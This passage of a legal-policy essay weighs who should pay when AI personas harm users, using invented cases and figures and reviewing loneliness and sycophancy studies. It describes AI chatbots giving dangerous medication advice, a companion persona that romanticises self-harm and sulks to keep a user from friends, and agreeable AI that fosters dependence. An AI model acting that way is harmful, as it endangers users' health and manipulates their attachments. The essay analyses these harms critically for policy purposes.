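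Even if Bowen Wan had lived in California, her parents would have had trouble using these laws after her death. She wasn't a child, ChatGPT reportedly helped her cut her epilepsy medicine without claiming to be a doctor, and SB 243's crisis protocol doesn't cover that kind of danger. But SB 243 expressly preserves other legal duties, so a company can't avoid a negligence or product liability claim just by complying with it.

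## Whether an agency rule would put the cost in the right place

The new statutes provide little compensation to adults who get bad advice from an AI doctor or are harmed by an AI partner, so courts will mostly decide these cases under older law. Judges have some freedom in how they extend that law. Whether they should extend apparent agency to personas depends partly on how companies would respond.

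### Why the company might be the right one to pay

Hinojosa, who writes about customer-service chatbots, argues that a loss should fall on whoever is best placed to prevent it. A business chooses to use a chatbot, sets its rules and can monitor what it tells people. Hinojosa argues that if businesses could disown a chatbot's promises, they would save money on cheap chatbots and leave customers to pay for the mistakes.

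The argument seems at least as strong for Dr Hale, the psychiatrist persona whose advice led Maya to stop taking lithium. The company picked the title, earns subscription fees from it and can change it more cheaply than anyone else.

To illustrate the incentive with invented figures, suppose Dr Hale has 200,000 subscribers, and each year ten of them are seriously injured because the persona gives advice no competent psychiatrist would give. Each injury costs $300,000 in treatment, lost earnings and suffering. The company could add a software check that blocks replies about changing a prescribed medicine and refers the user to the prescriber. It could also hire psychiatrists to read every reply before the user sees it.

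| What the company does | Yearly cost of precautions | Injuries a year | Yearly cost of injuries | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | 10 | $3 million | $3 million |
| Adds the check | $500,000 | 2 | $600,000 | $1.1 million |
| Adds the check and the psychiatrists | $20.5 million | 0 | $0 | $20.5 million |

The check is worth having, because it prevents $2.4 million of harm for $500,000. Hiring the psychiatrists isn't worthwhile, because they would cost $20 million and prevent only another $600,000 of harm. A company that never pays for injuries saves $500,000 by leaving the check out, while a company that pays for all of them saves $1.9 million by adding it. The second company still wouldn't hire the psychiatrists, because compensating the two remaining victims would cost less, at $3 a year per subscriber.

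Negligence law would also push the company to add the check, provided a jury could see that it was cheap and obvious. The two rules differ more over choices that juries rarely examine. One commentator, in a post published by the Institute for Law & AI, expects negligence cases to cover whether a company followed established safety practices, not whether it should have built a system with certain broad features. Suppose the company could make users more cautious, and prevent one of the two remaining injuries, by no longer calling the persona "your wellbeing guide", but would lose $200,000 in profit. A company that had to pay for the injury even if it wasn't negligent would drop the title, because the injury would cost it $300,000.

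This assumes that injured people sue and win. If only one in ten did, the company would expect to pay $300,000 a year instead of $3 million. It would then leave the check out, because the check costs more than $300,000. Each thing a claimant has to prove about her own beliefs lowers the share who win. Under apparent agency, the company behind Leo, the boyfriend persona that romanticised Nina's thoughts of self-harm, would expect to pay almost nothing however many users it harmed, because a boyfriend doesn't seem to represent anyone. A firm near bankruptcy, as Character Technologies was, also has little to lose from another judgment.

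Some arguments for making the company pay don't depend on incentives. *Just Strict Liability*, an article in the Cardozo Law Review, argues that handing relational work to machines that can't care is wrong in itself, even when it is efficient and low-risk, because it treats people as unworthy of human care. That reasoning would cover Leo. But it doesn't apply well when the user wanted software, and some people confide in chatbots because no human is listening.

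### Whether liability would keep useful products away

JURIST quotes the law professor John McGinnis, who sees "epistemological arrogance" in strict liability for AI. His objection has force, because a company can be sued for the injuries its product causes but isn't paid extra when the product helps someone. If Dr Hale persuades twenty subscribers to keep taking their lithium, the company collects the same fees as before. A company that pays for all the harm and earns money from only part of the good might close a service that helps more people than it hurts. The Foundation for American Innovation's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* (2025) lists COVID vaccines, SpaceX launches, mobile-phone towers and social media as technologies that developed with waivers from liability.

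Hinojosa replies that society shouldn't subsidise innovation that works only by shifting costs to consumers. That doesn't answer McGinnis, who is worried about benefits that nobody counts. A better reply is that apparent agency is narrower than strict liability, because the company pays only if a human in the same role would have acted wrongfully. Hospitals already have this liability for doctors they present as their own, and doctors also provide benefits that nobody fully pays for.

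The narrower rule also answers much of the objection in The Regulatory Review's *Encouraging Efficient Errors in AI Technologies* that strict liability ignores a company's precautions and punishes harmless mistakes along with serious ones. The company would not be liable if Dr Hale recommended a dull book, because nobody could sue a human psychiatrist for that. But the point about precautions still applies, since a careful company would pay for Dr Hale's rare bad advice. Social media gives little reason to trust the waivers, given Meta's settlement over children's safety.

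Logue, in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, would go further than an agency rule for physical injuries and make companies pay without any proof of fault. Logue's argument rests on three conditions:

- The company can reduce the risk more cheaply than anyone else.
- Consumers don't respond to the risk, partly because health insurers don't charge people more for using dangerous AI products.
- The injuries that remain are random enough to insure.

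Logue proposes replacing lawsuits in state courts with a federal scheme modelled on workers' compensation, with fixed benefits. Maya could then collect without proving that Dr Hale had fallen below a psychiatrist's standard of care. Logue would not extend the scheme to financial advice, because a falling market can hurt everyone at once and no insurer can spread that loss.

A similar problem could arise with chatbots. One faulty update could change the advice every subscriber receives on the same day, and insurers dislike losses that happen at the same time.

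How many useful products a liability rule would drive away is an empirical question that invented figures can't answer. With the check in place, Dr Hale's company would pay $5.50 a year per subscriber, which is small compared with the roughly $120 a year that Character.AI has charged for its premium version. A free app, or one whose users were injured far more often, might not survive. Voters seem to favour liability anyway. In The Argument's poll, reported in *We need to be able to sue AI companies*, 79% thought companies should definitely or probably be liable when following a chatbot's advice leads to harm. The question, as reported, didn't mention higher prices or fewer products.

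### Small firms that rent a model

Hinojosa assumes that a business controls its chatbot's training data, or at least accepts the risk that comes with it. A three-doctor clinic that rents a model from a large developer has no control over that data. If the developer updates the model overnight, the clinic's AI doctor may start giving different advice. An agency rule could make the clinic pay for the developer's mistakes and leave the market to firms big enough to take that risk.

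But the clinic controls much of what the patient sees. It chooses the persona's title, writes its instructions, and decides whether it should discuss medicines at all. Even Aesthetify, which had hired an outside firm to build its chatbot, easily got the false specialist titles fixed. The clinic could also use its contract to settle who finally pays, as a hospital can with independent doctors.

The comparison fails on bargaining power, because a hospital can negotiate with its emergency doctors, while a small clinic probably has to accept a large developer's standard terms. Insurance could protect the clinic if it could afford the coverage, but here too only experience will show whether it could.

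Regulators can also put duties on firms further up the supply chain, where apparent agency rarely applies. Fraser and colleagues describe an Australian online safety code that covers platforms distributing AI models, such as Hugging Face and GitHub. These platforms must give users a way to complain, report to the regulator, and require their customers to follow the code. Fines under the code can reach A$49.9 million.

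### Warnings in place of safer design

The strongest objection to an agency rule is that companies could avoid liability by giving users a notice. Apparent agency depends on what the user reasonably believed, and a notice can change that without any change to the product.

In the invented example, the check costs $500,000 a year, while a line under each reply stating that Dr Hale is fictional and that no clinician reviews the advice would cost almost nothing. If courts treated that line as the Texas Supreme Court treated Rhea Sampson's unread hospital forms, the company's expected liability could fall from $3 million to nearly zero. Most of the ten injuries would probably still happen, since Spearing and colleagues found that a general warning barely changed what readers believed.

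Hinojosa would not let businesses rely on boilerplate disclaimers when a chatbot speaks for them. Courts could go further and count a notice only if the company could show, from its own tests, that users understood it and acted differently. This wouldn't be onerous, because companies routinely run such tests on their products. It would, however, considerably change hospital law in states like Texas. Product liability law needs the change less, because many courts already hold that a warning doesn't excuse a danger the company could reasonably have designed out.

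### What users stand to lose

If liability made companions scarcer or colder, some users might be worse off. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence of a benefit. In one experiment, people spent 15 minutes with a chatbot, with another person, on YouTube or doing nothing. Average loneliness scores fell from 33.5 to 26.8 after the chatbot and from 38.4 to 31.3 after the human conversation, about a quarter of a standard deviation each. YouTube made no significant difference, and people who did nothing became lonelier.

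The groups were small, with 54 people in the chatbot group and 46 in the human one. In a larger experiment, 314 people completed daily sessions with a companion for a week, and the sessions consistently reduced their loneliness.

Longer trials have been less encouraging. In *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, Li, Folk and colleagues (2026) assigned 296 first-year students to text a stranger in their year, chat with a caring bot called Sam, or write a one-sentence journal entry every day for two weeks. Only the students who texted a stranger became less lonely. Their loneliness fell by about 9%, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Sam eased negative mood more than journaling did. The trial's senior author, Elizabeth Dunn, suggests that companions might still help more isolated people, such as elderly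 adults, according to the University of British Columbia's announcement, *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026).

The three-week trial in which a companion did no better than word games, reported in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), used Replika, a real product. The largest experiment, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Making the model more or less eager for a relationship made no detectable difference to participants' emotional health, loneliness or social connections. At the end of the four weeks, people who discussed personal matters had slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than people who discussed politics.

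A product that steers its users towards other people may do better. Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, gave some of 486 American students the wellness app Flourish for six weeks and put the others on a waiting list. Loneliness fell in both groups over the term, but slightly faster among those with the app, whose sense of belonging also rose slightly. Depression and anxiety didn't change significantly.

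Two of the researchers work for Flourish's maker, and De Freitas, another author, advises the company and owns shares in it. He also led the study in which Flourish was the only app that never manipulated departing users, which is a reason for some caution about that comparison too.

Giving up AI can also reduce loneliness. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or a single day. The two-week group became less lonely by 0.10 standard deviations relative to the one-day group and met more people in person. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity. Some reported asking friends or colleagues questions they would otherwise have typed into it, and a rule about personas would not affect that substitution.

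Companions therefore seem to offer short-lived relief to the average user, and possibly more to isolated people, whom these trials didn't recruit. New York State gives free AI companions to older residents, and Huntington, in *AI Companions and Family Law*, notes that users report good experiences, though such reports are weaker evidence than a trial. An agency rule poses little threat to these benefits, because it would rarely make a company liable for a companion that acts as a friend. The objection is stronger against broader duties that would cover such companions.

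### Dependence without a false statement

Users can become dependent on an AI that never deceives them. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week study of 1,364 Americans. Three groups discussed personal problems every other day with an AI that agreed with them, stayed neutral or challenged them, depending on the group, and a fourth group used no AI. People with the agreeable AI reported less satisfaction with their real-life social interactions than people with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), although they spent just as much time with others.

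The difference is small, and satisfaction was an exploratory measure. But when 500 other people tried all three versions without labels, 54.6% wanted to keep talking to the agreeable one.

In the British experiment, 23% of the four-week participants grew sadder about ending their conversations while enjoying the AI less. For every 23 people who talked to a relationship-seeking AI instead of a distant one, about one more showed this pattern. When the conversations were also personal, it was one more for every 11 people. These figures reflect trends in people's own ratings over a month, not diagnoses of addiction.

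Apparent agency does not help these users, for the same reasons it does not help Nina. Gordon-Tapiero's product-liability proposal could treat the design as a defect. Other scholars would impose duties on the company whether or not its product is defective.

Fraser and colleagues compare companies that sell AI companions with polluters, which keep the profits while other people bear the damage. They would require providers to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm and to act in users' best interests. They point out that Britain began with a similar idea for online platforms but ended up with a list of specific rules that protects any platform that follows them. They want regulators and industry to write guidance together, but leave the details of the duty to future work.

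Huntington, a law professor at Columbia, starts from family law, which exists partly because people's attachments to each other make them vulnerable. Family law lets the state step in when one side of a relationship has too much power, and Huntington sees the same imbalance between users and technology companies. The law also requires human therapists to be trained and licensed, and Huntington questions why therapy bots should not face similar requirements.

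Columbia University's *The Law of Attachment* describes Huntington's approach, under which regulators would ask whether users can detach from a companion, whether the company clearly tells them that the companion's care is synthetic, and whether the company guards against coercive intimacy. Leo would do badly on the last question because he sulked when Nina saw her friends, even though he never lied to her about being software. But family law seldom awards damages for an unhappy relationship, so it is a better model for regulators than for users seeking compensation.

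*It's Time for Accountability* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, asks Congress for a narrower duty that protects only minors. Companies would have to take precautions against foreseeable harm in designing and running chatbots, test them for child safety and publish the results. The group points to ChatGPT for Teens, which the nonprofit Common Sense Media rated an "unacceptable risk" in October 2026 because it didn't reliably direct teenagers in crisis to a hotline or a professional. A duty limited to minors is easier to pass and to defend in court, but it wouldn't cover Nina, who is 19.

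The hardest question for any duty towards adults is what counts as a breach when most users prefer the product as it is. Companies will argue, fairly, that a court penalising them for making a companion too agreeable would be overruling adults' informed choices. The best reply is that people choose based on a few conversations, while attachment grows over weeks. In the British experiment, the relationship-seeking AI's appeal faded as users' sadness at parting from it increased.

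Lawmakers could avoid much of the difficulty by regulating how companies' products respond when users try to leave. A rule against programming a companion to beg or sulk when someone logs off doesn't require a judge to decide how much affection is good for people.

Compensation would still be difficult, because the effects in these studies are small on average. A regulator could order a design change based on evidence of one extra case of dependence per 23 users, but Nina would have to prove that the design caused her own dependence.
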